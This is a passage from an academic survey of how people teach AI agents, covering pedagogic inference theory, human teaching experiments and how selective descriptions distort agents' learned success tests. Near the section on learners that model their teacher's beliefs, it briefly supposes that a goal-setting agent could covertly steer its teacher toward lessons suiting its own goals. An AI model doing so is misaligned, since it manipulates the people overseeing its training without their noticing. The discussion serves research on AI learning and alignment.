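| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
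| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These gains are large, but both the person and the robot differ between the two columns, so the comparison doesn't show how much a designer could gain by changing the robot alone. In the ordinary version, the person ignores what the robot might infer, and the robot assumes this.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to an answer. Earlier methods had to consider every way of matching the person's actions to recipes, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of recipes. Because the person knows the recipe, the new method can compute their best reply directly, which cut the time for a problem with three recipes from about 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

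They then paired robots trained to expect teaching with different simulated people. When the person taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if the person was noisy. When the person didn't teach, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational person and about 40% with a noisy one, so the method's success depends largely on having a partner who teaches.

The lessons in these solutions can look odd. In one game, a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Anyone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes, so the robot can infer from the pause that the person wants a sandwich. Adding another ingredient would not show which dish the person wants, because soup and sandwiches share the rest. It is uncertain whether real cooks would think of this. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs in a pilot study with people, but they call it very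 preliminary.

Two sensible partners can still misunderstand each other if they expect different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue one, and a robot that can fetch a red object or a blue one. The person could press the blue button to request the blue object or to request the red one, and either convention satisfies the equations as long as both sides expect it. People tend to settle on the more obvious convention, and a designer would have to build that tendency into the robot.

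*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a condition under which a person's action identifies their goal to a robot, assuming the person anticipates how the robot will respond. Each action that is best for the person under one goal must be strictly worse than the best action under every other goal. The robot's belief then converges on the right goal as the person approaches perfect rationality. There is no such guarantee when the person acts more noisily, and the kitchen results suggest that noise can hurt performance.

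### When the person is not teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: interpreting a teacher literally, or interpreting a naive person as a teacher. Their theorem covers every game in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff, U. It involves four policies:

- H₀, a literal person, who pursues the task without regard to what the robot learns;
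- R₀, a literal robot, which responds as well as possible to H₀;
- H₁, a pedagogic person, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does;
- R₁, a pedagogic robot, which responds as well as possible to H₁.

The payoffs always come in this order:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has one step for each inequality. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with H₁. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by definition. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with H₀. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The proof holds for any task, and the person need not be rational as long as their teaching doesn't make the result worse.

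The two-goal example illustrates the order. Let the shared payoff be the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true goal. The payoff is 0 if the learner is certain of the true goal and very negative if it is confident in the wrong one. When the goal is B, the selective teacher sends signal 1 a quarter of the time. The pragmatic learner therefore gives A a probability of 0.80 when it sees signal 1.

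| Teacher | Learner | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | Pragmatic | −0.31 |
| Selective | Literal | −0.34 |
| Naive | Literal | −0.48 |
| Naive | Pragmatic | −0.51 |

Most of the gain in this example comes from the teacher. A literal learner gains 0.14 when its teacher becomes selective, and a pragmatic learner, which allows for that selection, gains only another 0.03. The literal learner is more robust only in the sense that its worst case is better. The pragmatic learner does better on average if more than about 57% of teachers are selective.

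Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 real people, collected in an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues that compared showing a task with merely doing it. Each participant crossed a small grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or subtracted 2 points, which makes eight possible sets of rules. The robot had to infer the right set from the path. One group earned points only for their own path. The other group knew that a learner would see their path, and they also earned whatever the learner scored afterwards.

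As expected from the theorem, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its failure to do better with human teachers came from how real teachers differ from the model.

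One difference is that people with a reason to teach don't always do so. In the teaching group, 30% fitted the literal model better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop is too small to explain the result with real people, so they must depart from the model in other ways too.

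### Estimating how the teacher chooses

A designer might reply that the robot needn't commit to either assumption. If it gave equal odds to a naive and a selective teacher, it would expect signal 1 for B 3/8 of the time, and would believe A with probability 0.73 after seeing signal 1. It could then update those odds with experience. For example, if it later learned that the goal was B in eight lessons and that the teacher had used signal 1 in four of them, a naive teacher would be about three times as likely as a selective one to have produced that record.

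Shafto and colleagues similarly suggest that a learner could estimate α from the examples a teacher provides. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets (2023)* applies a related idea to language by estimating, from games in which one player describes a colour to another, how far speakers reason about their listeners. Such estimates are therefore feasible, at least in simple settings.

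Milli and Dragan tried a version of this. Their blend of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the pedagogic robot inferred the rules no more accurately when it used the blend. They explain how this can happen with an example of two goals and nine lessons, in which only one of the three signals is ambiguous. The ambiguous signal came twice from goal 2 and once from goal 1.

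The first model of the teacher treats the ambiguous signal as equally likely under both goals, so a robot that uses it can only toss a coin. The second model treats the signal as twice as likely under goal 2, which gives the robot the right odds. But the second model also badly underestimates how often the teacher sends the clear signal for goal 2. This hurts its predictions and does no harm to the robot, which recognises the clear signal anyway. The second model is therefore worse at predicting signals and better at identifying goals: it gives the true goals a joint probability of 4/27, against 1/8 for the first. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 where its own data require 2, a slip that would reverse this comparison.)

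The designer should therefore judge a model of the teacher by how well it recovers goals rather than how well it predicts demonstrations. Milli and Dragan mention this option but warn that such a model is harder to fit. This approach also requires lessons for which someone has recorded the true goal. Milli and Dragan suggest it may be better to keep the robot simple and make it easier for people to teach. This is consistent with the two-goal example, where most of the gain came from the teacher.

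Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about deep reasoning. They prove that small differences between teacher and learner, in their prior beliefs or in their view of which signals fit which hypotheses, change the result of the full procedure only slightly. In their simulations, such differences harmed the full procedure less than a single round. A high α makes both versions more sensitive to these differences, because a very selective teacher and learner exaggerate any disagreement.

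The effect can still be noticeable. In the two-goal example, if a teacher with goal A mistakenly uses signal 2 one time in a hundred and the learner allows for this, the full procedure leads the learner to give goal A a probability of 0.91 after seeing signal 1, instead of 1. More importantly, the proof concerns two partners who both follow the procedure from slightly different starting points. A naive teacher doesn't follow it at all, so the result of Wang and colleagues gives no protection against the mistake that worries Milli and Dragan.

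### An agent with goals of its own

These models make different assumptions about the learner's goal. In Shafto and colleagues' model, the learner tries to infer what the teacher has in mind, and the model does not cover acting on that inference. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot aims from the start for the best outcome by the person's standards and lacks only information about those standards. Fisac and colleagues keep this assumption but change the assumptions about how the person behaves. Milli and Dragan allow any payoff that both sides share, including the accuracy of the robot's inference.

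Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend the shared reward by contrasting robots with employees. They argue that an employer has to design incentives because employees have desires of their own, whereas an artificial agent goes wrong only because its designers cannot say exactly what they want. An autotelic agent is more like the employee. DECSTR, for example, gets no reward for working out which pattern someone else would like.

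The agent may therefore have little reason to learn from a teacher. In the cooperative game, finding out θ raises the robot's reward, whereas an autotelic agent benefits only if the teacher's goal is useful to it, perhaps because it offers fast learning progress.

Milli and Dragan's proof also fails when the person's payoff is U_H and the agent's is U_R. The first and third inequalities hold because the agent responds as well as possible, so they now concern U_R. The middle one holds because the person's teaching improves the outcome, and it concerns U_H. The three no longer form a chain, so a literal learner may or may not be the safer choice.

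A teacher may also have less reason to be accurate. If the agent weighs the teacher's goals against its own, as Sigaud and colleagues would like, the teacher might get more help by exaggerating how much a goal matters. A sensible agent would then discount what the teacher shows it. Equations for a teacher who only wants to inform do not describe this situation.

All these models also need a common list of possible goals, which the teacher and the agent can't easily rely on having. An agent that invents goals may be considering some that have never occurred to the teacher. If the teacher's goal is missing from the agent's list, the agent gives it zero probability, and under Bayes' rule no lesson can raise that.

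A designer could keep part of the theory by separating understanding a goal from adopting it. A teacher and an agent can both want the agent to know which goal the teacher means, even if the agent then decides to do something else. If their shared payoff is how accurately the agent identifies that goal, the theorem holds again, but only for the inference from a signal to a goal. It does not establish whether the agent will practise that goal or change its test for success.

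Another option is to make the person's reward the agent's only final objective, and to let the agent choose its own goals only as practice for pursuing it. This restores the shared reward. It would also make the agent easier to steer in principle, since the agent would have no reason to keep a practice goal once the person wanted something else. But the agent's goals would be its own only in a limited sense, and its designer would have to ensure that rewards for practice never outweighed what the person wanted.

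## Experiments with human teachers and learners

Milli and Dragan reanalysed demonstrations from an earlier experiment and found that people don't always teach as the formal models assume. That experiment and others like it show in more detail what changes when a person starts to teach.

### Showing a task and doing it

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares two models of a demonstrator. A person who is doing a task favours actions that lead to more reward. A person who is showing it follows Shafto and colleagues' rule for teachers, with whole paths as the examples. They favour paths from which an observer who thinks they are just doing the task would infer the true rewards, and the model includes only this one round of reasoning.

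The two models can disagree even when every path ends at the goal. For example, a person might start in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. Someone who just wants to reach X can go up and then left, or left and then up. Someone heading for Y could also end up at X by going up and then turning the wrong way, which takes one mistake, while going left and then up would take two. Left-then-up is therefore better evidence for X, and the showing model predicts that people will prefer it.

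In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. People in the "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. People in the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner who did not know the goal would do after watching them. For two of the goals, the models predict different paths for showing and doing, and each of these goals came up three times. The showing group took the more informative path an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, where the models predict no difference, so the models explain only part of people's behavior.

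The second experiment used the coloured tiles that Milli and Dragan later reused. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it visited a wider range of safe colours and often stepped back and forth between them, returning to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. These detours didn't lower their score, because safe tiles and white tiles both scored zero and extra steps carried no penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people would give up reward to teach, as the person does in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example.

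Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. It recovered the rewards more accurately from showing than from doing, whether the paths came from people or from the models. They plot this gain as a smaller distance between learned and true rewards, but don't report a number for it or a significance test. The result suggests that a machine can benefit from a teacher's choices even if it isn't designed to recognize teaching.

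### Observers who know that someone is teaching them

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replayed the 464 paths from the tile experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. They told only half of these participants that the demonstrator was trying to show them the safe colours.

Seeing paths from people who were showing raised observers' odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5, and knowing about the teaching raised them by a factor of 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 78% of the time with a better demonstration and 73% with the extra information. On a scale from 0 to 100, better demonstrations raised confidence by 3.3 points and the information about teaching raised it by 3.6. Knowing about the teaching therefore increased confidence about as much as better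 demonstrations did, but improved accuracy much less.

Milli and Dragan worried about a learner that assumes a person is teaching when they are not. Some observers in the experiment were in this position, because they believed they were watching a lesson when the other person was only doing the task. There was no sign that the information helped these observers less than it helped the others, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

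Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) report this experiment again in *Communication in Action* and add one in which demonstrators could lose points by teaching. Players lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried the player two squares instead of one, which could take them safely over a red tile. Strong jumpers did this three-quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter. Of the 80 demonstrators, 41 had to show a partner whether their jumpers were strong or weak, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

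These 41 people jumped more often, and the odds that a given jump risked a red tile were about 2.7 times as high as in the other group. A risky jump is informative even if it fails, because normally only someone who believed the jumper was strong would try it. If the observer only counted how often jumps succeed, there would be little reason to take the risk, since safe jumps would teach just as well. People therefore seem to expect observers to reason about their intentions, and will take risks to exploit this, at least when the partner's answer is worth five times the penalty.

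When 320 new people watched these demonstrations, their odds of answering correctly were more than twice as high when the demonstrator was trying to teach. Knowing that the demonstrator was teaching had no effect on their accuracy or confidence. Ho and colleagues suggest that the observer's interpretation could add little because there were only two possible answers, instead of eight sets of tile rules. Some observers may also have guessed that they were watching a lesson. In both tasks, as in the two-goal example, what the demonstrator did mattered more than what the observer knew about it.

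The context can matter more for young children. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult, tidying up, put a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult either dropped the block, placed it there without comment or told the child to watch. The children then received similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds who had been told to watch tried harder to pick up paperclips with them, but three-year-olds did not show this pattern. These four-year-olds had apparently concluded that such blocks are generally magnetic, and did not easily give up the idea when their own blocks failed to pick up the paperclips.

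### Fitting the lesson to what the learner knows

Gweon, Shafto and Schulz (2018), in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, tested whether children take into account that a good lesson for a beginner can waste an expert's time. They used toys with 20 identical buttons, only three of which played music. A newcomer would probably assume that all the buttons worked, so a teacher would have to press all 20 to correct that assumption. A learner who had already seen similar toys would need to see only the three that worked.

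In the first experiment, 184 children aged four to seven watched one puppet teacher press every button and another press only the working ones. The children then chose which teacher they would rather learn from. When the puppet learners already knew about such toys, 62% of the children preferred the selective teacher, compared with 38% when the learners were new to the toys.

In the second experiment, 80 children did the teaching. Among five- and six-year-olds, 70% pressed every button for a puppet that knew nothing about the toys, and 25% did so for a puppet that had watched them explore three similar toys. Among four-year-olds, 40% did so in both cases. Gweon and colleagues caution that the first task may have been too demanding for the youngest children, many of whom failed its memory questions. However, the simpler second task gave the same result.

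By the age of five or six, children choose examples partly by what they expect a particular learner to conclude, as the formal models require. They could do this because they knew what the puppet had seen. The teacher of an autotelic agent often won't know what the agent has experienced, since it may have practised thousands of goals while nobody was watching.

### When teacher and learner see different things

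A teacher may also be wrong about what the learner can perceive. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) studied this with 164 pairs of people. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw only shapes and colours. Circles gained points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. The colour of a circle or square showed how many points it gained or lost.

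All the teachers could see the objects' values, but only some could also see the shapes and colours. After each round, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. The table gives the learners' average final scores.

| Method of teaching | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

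People who played alone with the learner's view also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who could not see the shapes and colours gave learners no advantage on average. These teachers tended to write about positions, such as the top left corner being best, which did not help once the objects had moved. Demonstrations avoid this problem because learners interpret the teacher's actions using their own view. For example, when the teacher steers the robot towards a 9, the learner sees the robot pick up a pink circle.

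When messages worked, they conveyed finer distinctions than demonstrations did. The most valuable objects were circles of one colour, and only learners who received messages from teachers with the full view gave that combination its proper weight. Learners who watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general. An agent that built its success test from the demonstrations might accept any circle, while one that used the messages could learn to look for the best ones. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) similarly reports that, in simulations with artificial teachers and learners, demonstration works better on easy tasks and language on harder ones.

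Most demonstrators in this game played as well as they could, even though their own points did not count and they could have picked up a single object to make its value clear. Sumers and colleagues found no clear teaching strategy even in the rounds where demonstrators played less well. Eight seconds may have been too short to plan a lesson. People who teach deliberately in one task may not do so in another, and a pragmatic learner would need to notice the difference.

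Perception is likely to be a bigger problem when the learner is a machine. The human learners in the game could see every feature that mattered, even when their teachers could not, but DECSTR registers only which blocks are close together or stacked. It cannot represent what a person means by a "tidy" tower, and a demonstration would not help if tidy and untidy towers produced the same pattern.

### Learners that model their teacher's beliefs

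One remedy is for the learner to work out what the teacher thinks the learner knows, which psychologists call second-order theory of mind. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025), a short proposal without results, explains why this might help. A robot that chooses its feedback only to speed up its own learning may seem confused when it is not, leading the teacher to reteach things the robot has already mastered.

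*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tested the idea with 30 people, who each taught three virtual learners to sort cards into two bins. The cards differed in colour, fill, number and shape, and only one of these mattered. For example, red cards might go in the first bin, blue in the second and green in either. The teacher placed one card at a time, and the learner replied with a statement such as "I'm unsure if the Class is Color."

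The researchers expected teachers to keep placing cards that fit the rule, such as one red card after another, and to neglect cards that would rule out other explanations. A red diamond in the first bin, for example, leaves open whether the rule is about red cards or diamonds. The learner with second-order theory of mind compared several models of the teacher, some with these habits and some without, against the cards the teacher placed. When it estimated that the teacher had misjudged what the learner knew, it added a second statement, for instance that the teacher seemed to mean shape but that fill was still possible.

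The other two learners had no model of the teacher's beliefs. To keep the comparison fair, they could also make two statements at once, but both were about their own uncertainty. One made these paired statements when the learner with the second-order model would have spoken, and the other made them at random.

After a two-statement reply, people placed more informative cards for the second-order learner than for the other two. For this comparison, Callaghan and colleagues left out the random learner's first two steps, when almost any card is informative. After a single statement, the second-order learner and the one that shared its timing both did better than the random learner, so the timing of the feedback seems to matter as well as its content.

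The gains in efficiency were much weaker. People made somewhat fewer premature attempts to end the session (p just under 0.10) and placed somewhat fewer cards in total (p about 0.08), but neither overall difference reached the usual threshold for significance. The earlier proposal had planned to measure essentially the same two outcomes: how often the teacher wrongly believes that the learner has understood, and how many rounds the learner needs. Thinking time, session length and the number of cards placed after the learner already knew the rule did not differ.

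People rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for each of the others) but were no more confident about what it knew. Many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they could not tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too simple to reveal larger benefits.

This approach fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion to make teaching easier for people, since the learner improves the lessons as well as its interpretation of them. It also changed how people taught, though they noticed little difference between the learners. That seems harmless when the learner's only goal is to learn a sorting rule. But an agent that sets its own goals might use the same kind of model to steer its teacher towards lessons that suit those goals, and the teacher might not notice.

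### How teaching can limit exploration

Even an accurate lesson can discourage a learner from looking further. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 children aged four and five a toy with four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a mirror. Some children first saw an adult make it squeak, in one of three ways. All the children then played with the toy alone. The last column of the table shows how many of the other three functions they found.

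| How the squeak was introduced | Kinds of action tried | Playtime spent on the squeaker | Other functions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult taught it | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Adult taught it, then broke off to do something else | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Adult seemed to discover it by accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Adult did not show it | 6.15 | not measured | 1.15 |

Children who had received the full lesson also stopped playing soonest, after about two minutes on average.

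Bonawitz and colleagues had predicted this from the same equations as Shafto and colleagues. Suppose a child thinks there is an even chance that the toy also has a hidden light. An accidental squeak is equally likely with or without a light, so the child's belief stays at 1/2. But suppose a knowledgeable teacher would show the light nine times out of ten if there were one. When the teacher shows only the squeak, the child's belief in a light should fall to

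0.1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.09.

An interruption weakens this inference because the teacher might have been about to show the light. This explains why the second group kept exploring even though they had heard the same words and seen the same demonstration as the first.

A second experiment, with 64 children, varied whom the adult was teaching. Children found an average of 0.50 other functions after a lesson of their own and 0.75 after overhearing a lesson to another child, but 1.31 after overhearing one to an adult. This also follows from the equations, since a teacher chooses examples for a particular learner, and an adult may already know things that a child does not. The researchers acknowledge that the children may have paid less attention when the learner was their own parent, but the children learned about the squeak equally well.

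The children reasoned sensibly but reached a false conclusion, because the adult knew about the other functions and deliberately didn't mention them. A teacher who showed all four functions would have left little to discover. But no teacher can show what nobody has discovered yet, and making such discoveries is one of the main reasons to build an agent that sets its own goals.

Whether an autotelic agent would have the same problem depends on how it learns from a teacher. DECSTR draws no conclusion from what its partner leaves out, and it moves on once it has mastered a group of goals. A pragmatic agent would be more at risk, because it treats omissions as evidence. Making an agent better at understanding its teacher could therefore make it worse at finding its own goals, unless the agent also estimated how much the teacher knew.

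Leaving functions out of a demonstration is also an unreliable way to steer an agent. A teacher who demonstrates only one function of a toy may mean that the toy does nothing else, that its other functions are not worth learning, or that the agent should leave them alone. The agent can safely explore in the first two cases if it has time to spare, but it should not explore in the third.

Some ways of teaching may not limit a child's exploration. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) tested 148 preschoolers with a similar toy. When an adult taught a function by demonstrating it, children then tried 4.44 kinds of action on average. When children found a function themselves and the adult then told them that this was how to play with the toy, they tried 5.75, close to the roughly 6.1 tried by children who received no teaching. Both taught groups spent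 just over half their time on the function the adult had pointed out. Commenting on a child's discovery thus seemed to draw attention to it without discouraging the child from looking for others.

This is encouraging for guided play, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers replaced ten children who could not or would not find a function on their own, which may have left more active explorers in the groups that had to discover one. The difference in how many other functions the children found was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When Zsoldos and Király pooled the groups, children who had received either kind of teaching tried fewer kinds of action than the rest, averaging 5.09 compared with 6.12.

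A teacher's wording may also help. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes research in which children copied unnecessary actions less faithfully when an adult presented the actions as one person's habit instead of "how we do it". With an artificial learner that understands language, a teacher could be even more explicit and say, for example, "this is one thing it does, and there may be others".

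### Teaching a learner that wants something else

In most of these experiments, the learner only had to work out what the teacher meant, and the researchers often paid both teacher and learner when the learner succeeded, an arrangement similar to the shared payoff in the formal models. The results are therefore a reasonable test of how people convey a goal, but the observers who judged which tiles were safe never had to choose between the teacher's goal and one of their own.

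The children who played alone with a toy come closest to a self-directed learner. Nobody told them what to achieve, and a short lesson changed how they spent their time. Of the four places where a partner can act, the lesson affected which goals the learner practises. We can't tell from this whether the children's idea of success changed, and the adults never asked them to stop squeaking the toy and do something else. The researchers observed them for only a few minutes, whereas an agent might keep practising for weeks after its teacher had left.

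Only two of the studies with human teachers had a machine learner. One was an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which processed recorded paths and had no goals. The other, Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner, responded to a live teacher and tried to correct the teacher's beliefs, but it had no reason to prefer a different rule.

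## Simulated partners that choose what to describe

When a program stands in for the human teacher, researchers can train many copies of an agent that sets its own goals, and change one feature of the teaching at a time. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, used such a partner to train an agent called IMAGINE. The partner only describes what the agent has done, without giving instructions or rewards. From these descriptions, the agent learns to tell when it has achieved a goal.

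### From a description to a success test

IMAGINE acts in Playground, a flat simulated world in which each scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types, such as cats, cacti, lamps and food. The agent can move around, pick things up, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water, while plants grow only with water. A simple grammar produces 256 sentences describing achievable goals, all beginning with "go", "grasp" or "grow". The partner uses 192 of them, and the researchers held back the other 64 to test how the agent handles goals that nobody had described.

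Each episode runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses a goal in the form of a sentence, such as "grasp red cat". Before it has heard any descriptions, it uses random numbers in place of a goal.
2. The partner puts the objects needed for that goal into the scene and fills the remaining places at random.
3. The agent acts until the episode ends.
4. The partner inspects the final state and utters every sentence in its stock that is true of it.
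5. The agent adds these sentences to its list of known goals.
6. The agent stores the final state with each of these sentences as a success, and with every other known goal as a failure.

The last step can be written as a rule. Let K be the set of known goals and D(s) the set of sentences that the partner used for final state s. The label for goal g is then

r(s, g) = 1 if g is in D(s)

r(s, g) = 0 if g is in K but not in D(s).

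A goal outside K gets no label, so the partner's silence has no effect on a goal it has never mentioned. Once the partner has mentioned a goal, its silence about that goal counts as "not achieved". This rule is sound as long as the partner lists every true sentence in its stock.

A neural network trained on these labels becomes the success test. It takes a state and a sentence, checks each object in turn together with the agent's own body, and outputs yes if any object fits the sentence. All the agent's rewards come from this network. The agent also uses it for hindsight relabelling, testing 40 possible goals against each stored move and favouring those it classifies as met.

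After training, the agents succeeded 95% of the time on goals that the partner had described, in scenes they had not seen. Colas and colleagues also tested agents on 64 goals that the partner had not described. Agents that could invent goals succeeded on 76% of attempts, compared with 51% for agents that could not. IMAGINE invents goals by swapping words. If it has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable and can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree".

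The partner never says that a plant has grown. At first, the agent brought plants food as often as water, as it would for an animal. But its success test rewarded it only for bringing water, most likely because the network responds to a change in an object's size when the goal is to grow something. The agent gradually switched to water. The test it had learned from descriptions of growing animals corrected its behaviour with plants, without further help from the partner.

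The test was less reliable on goals the partner had not described. In a separate trial on 50,000 recorded episodes, Colas and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect test. It scored 0.98 on described goals and 0.64 on undescribed ones. Eight of the undescribed goals contained the word "flower", which the partner never used, and the agent could neither judge these goals well nor invent them. Learning from the descriptions also depended on the network's design. A network that took in the whole scene at once, instead of object by object, scored only 0.60 on the described goals.

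Sigaud and colleagues argue that the partner guides how the agent represents goals by describing some interactions and leaving out others. This follows from the design, but the experiments never compare two partners with different interests. The partner leaves out the sentences that the researchers needed for testing.

### When the partner is away or says less

Colas and colleagues varied how often the partner was present and how much it said, with five training runs for each arrangement. They compared the results on undescribed goals with those of agents that had a full-time partner but could not invent goals.

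| Partner | Result for agents that invent goals |
|---|---|
| Present in a random 10% of episodes | About the same as the comparison agents |
| Present only for the first 10% of episodes | Significantly better |
| One true and one false sentence in every episode | About the same |
| One true and one false sentence in half of episodes | About the same |

The first two partners gave the same amount of feedback, so the difference in results came from its timing. Early feedback probably helps because the agent can use a good test for the rest of training, while an agent that gets only occasional feedback spends much longer with a poor one. Agents with the early partner trained without descriptions for 90% of their episodes, so their result is also the best evidence here that a learned success test keeps working after the partner has left.

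The results for the two partners that said less are harder to interpret. These partners told the agent that one sentence was false, which the usual partner never does, and the paper doesn't explain how the agent labelled the known goals that the partner left out. If the agent ignored those goals, the result suggests that a few explicit labels are enough. If it still stored them as failures, the result suggests that many wrong labels do little harm to performance on the test. The paper also doesn't indicate that the partner chose its one true sentence for its value as a lesson, as a teacher would.

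### What a selective teacher would do to the test

Suppose an episode ends with the agent in the top left corner, holding blue food that it has just used to grow a red cat. It has achieved three goals: "grow red cat", "grasp blue food" and "go top left". The agent has long been able to do the last two, so a teacher who wants to be helpful mentions only the first. If the agent already knows all three goals, it records the first as a success and wrongly records the other two as failures.

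In the formal models of teaching, a lesson is clearer when the teacher leaves out the obvious. IMAGINE's rule, however, requires the partner to leave nothing out. A partner that describes selectively therefore makes the success test unreliable, while one that describes everything loses the emphasis that makes a good lesson.

Suppose the teacher mentions the food in only 30% of the scenes where the agent is holding it. A classifier trained on the resulting labels will score such scenes at about 0.3. IMAGINE's cutoff is 0.5, so the agent would no longer reward itself for picking up food.

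However, IMAGINE balances its training examples so that successes make up a fifth of those for each goal, and this can protect the test. Imagine 1,000 stored scenes, in 50 of which the agent holds blue food. The teacher mentions it in 15, which leaves 35 wrong labels among 985 supposed failures. After balancing, successes have a weight of 0.2 and the wrong labels a weight of 0.8 × 35/985, or about 0.028. The score for holding food is then

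0.2 / (0.2 + 0.028) ≈ 0.88,

and the test survives. If the agent holds food in 500 of the 1,000 scenes, the same calculation gives about 0.38, and the test fails. The outcomes most at risk are thus the common ones, which are also the ones that a selective teacher would be most likely to stop mentioning.

This calculation treats the teacher's omissions as random, but a teacher omits things for a reason. If the teacher doesn't mention the food whenever an animal has grown, a test that takes the whole scene as input might learn that holding food counts as success only when nothing has grown. The agent would then have a reason to keep food away from animals while practising "grasp blue food". IMAGINE's own test can't learn this particular exception because it evaluates the food and the cat separately.

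### Possible remedies

Ignoring every goal that the partner leaves out is the simplest approach, but it gives the agent no examples of failure. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) points out that a classifier trained without negative examples learns to predict that every label applies. An agent that used such a classifier to judge its own success would reward itself whatever it did.

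They study photographs, where the same problem arises when an annotator names one object and training treats every other object as absent. They took fully labelled collections, kept one true label per image, and compared several ways of treating the rest, including giving less weight to labels assumed to be false, making the labels less absolute, and estimating the missing labels during training. The table shows mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks true labels above false ones.

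| Image collection | All labels known | One label, rest assumed false | One label, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 20 classes | 89.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| Everyday objects, 80 classes | 75.8 | 64.1 | 69.2 |
| Photographs from Flickr, 81 classes | 52.6 | 42.0 | 51.0 |
| Birds, 312 attributes | 32.1 | 19.1 | 20.3 |

The remedies recover much of the loss in the first three collections but very little in the bird collection, where more than 30 labels are true of the average image. Playground probably falls in between. Its grammar allows several sentences for the same event, such as "grow red cat" and "grow any animal", so at least thirteen sentences are true of the scene with the cat and the food. Cole and colleagues also removed labels at random, and acknowledge that real annotators have preferences. A teacher's preferences would be stronger, so these results probably overstate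 how well the remedies would work in teaching.

*Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats missing labels as unknown and encourages the classifier to stay undecided about them. An agent trained this way would withhold judgement about the food until someone had mentioned it often enough.

Researchers have met the same problem when training agents from demonstrations. One common method trains a network to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's and uses its output as the reward, so the network learns to treat everything the agent does as failure. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that as the agent improves, the network must distinguish the agent's successes from the expert's, so it relies on irrelevant details of the demonstrations, and the agent's successes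 can receive as little reward as its failures.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture, and let each E be the average penalty that the test would incur on a set of scenes if the right answer were always "no". Then

(1 − η) × E_failures = E_all − η × E_successes.

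The quantities on the right can be estimated without labelling any failures if the designer has a value for η. The method did much better than the usual one on a standard benchmark and two simulated robot tasks. But it assumes that the known successes are a fair sample of all successes, which is false when a teacher mentions food only when it makes a good lesson.

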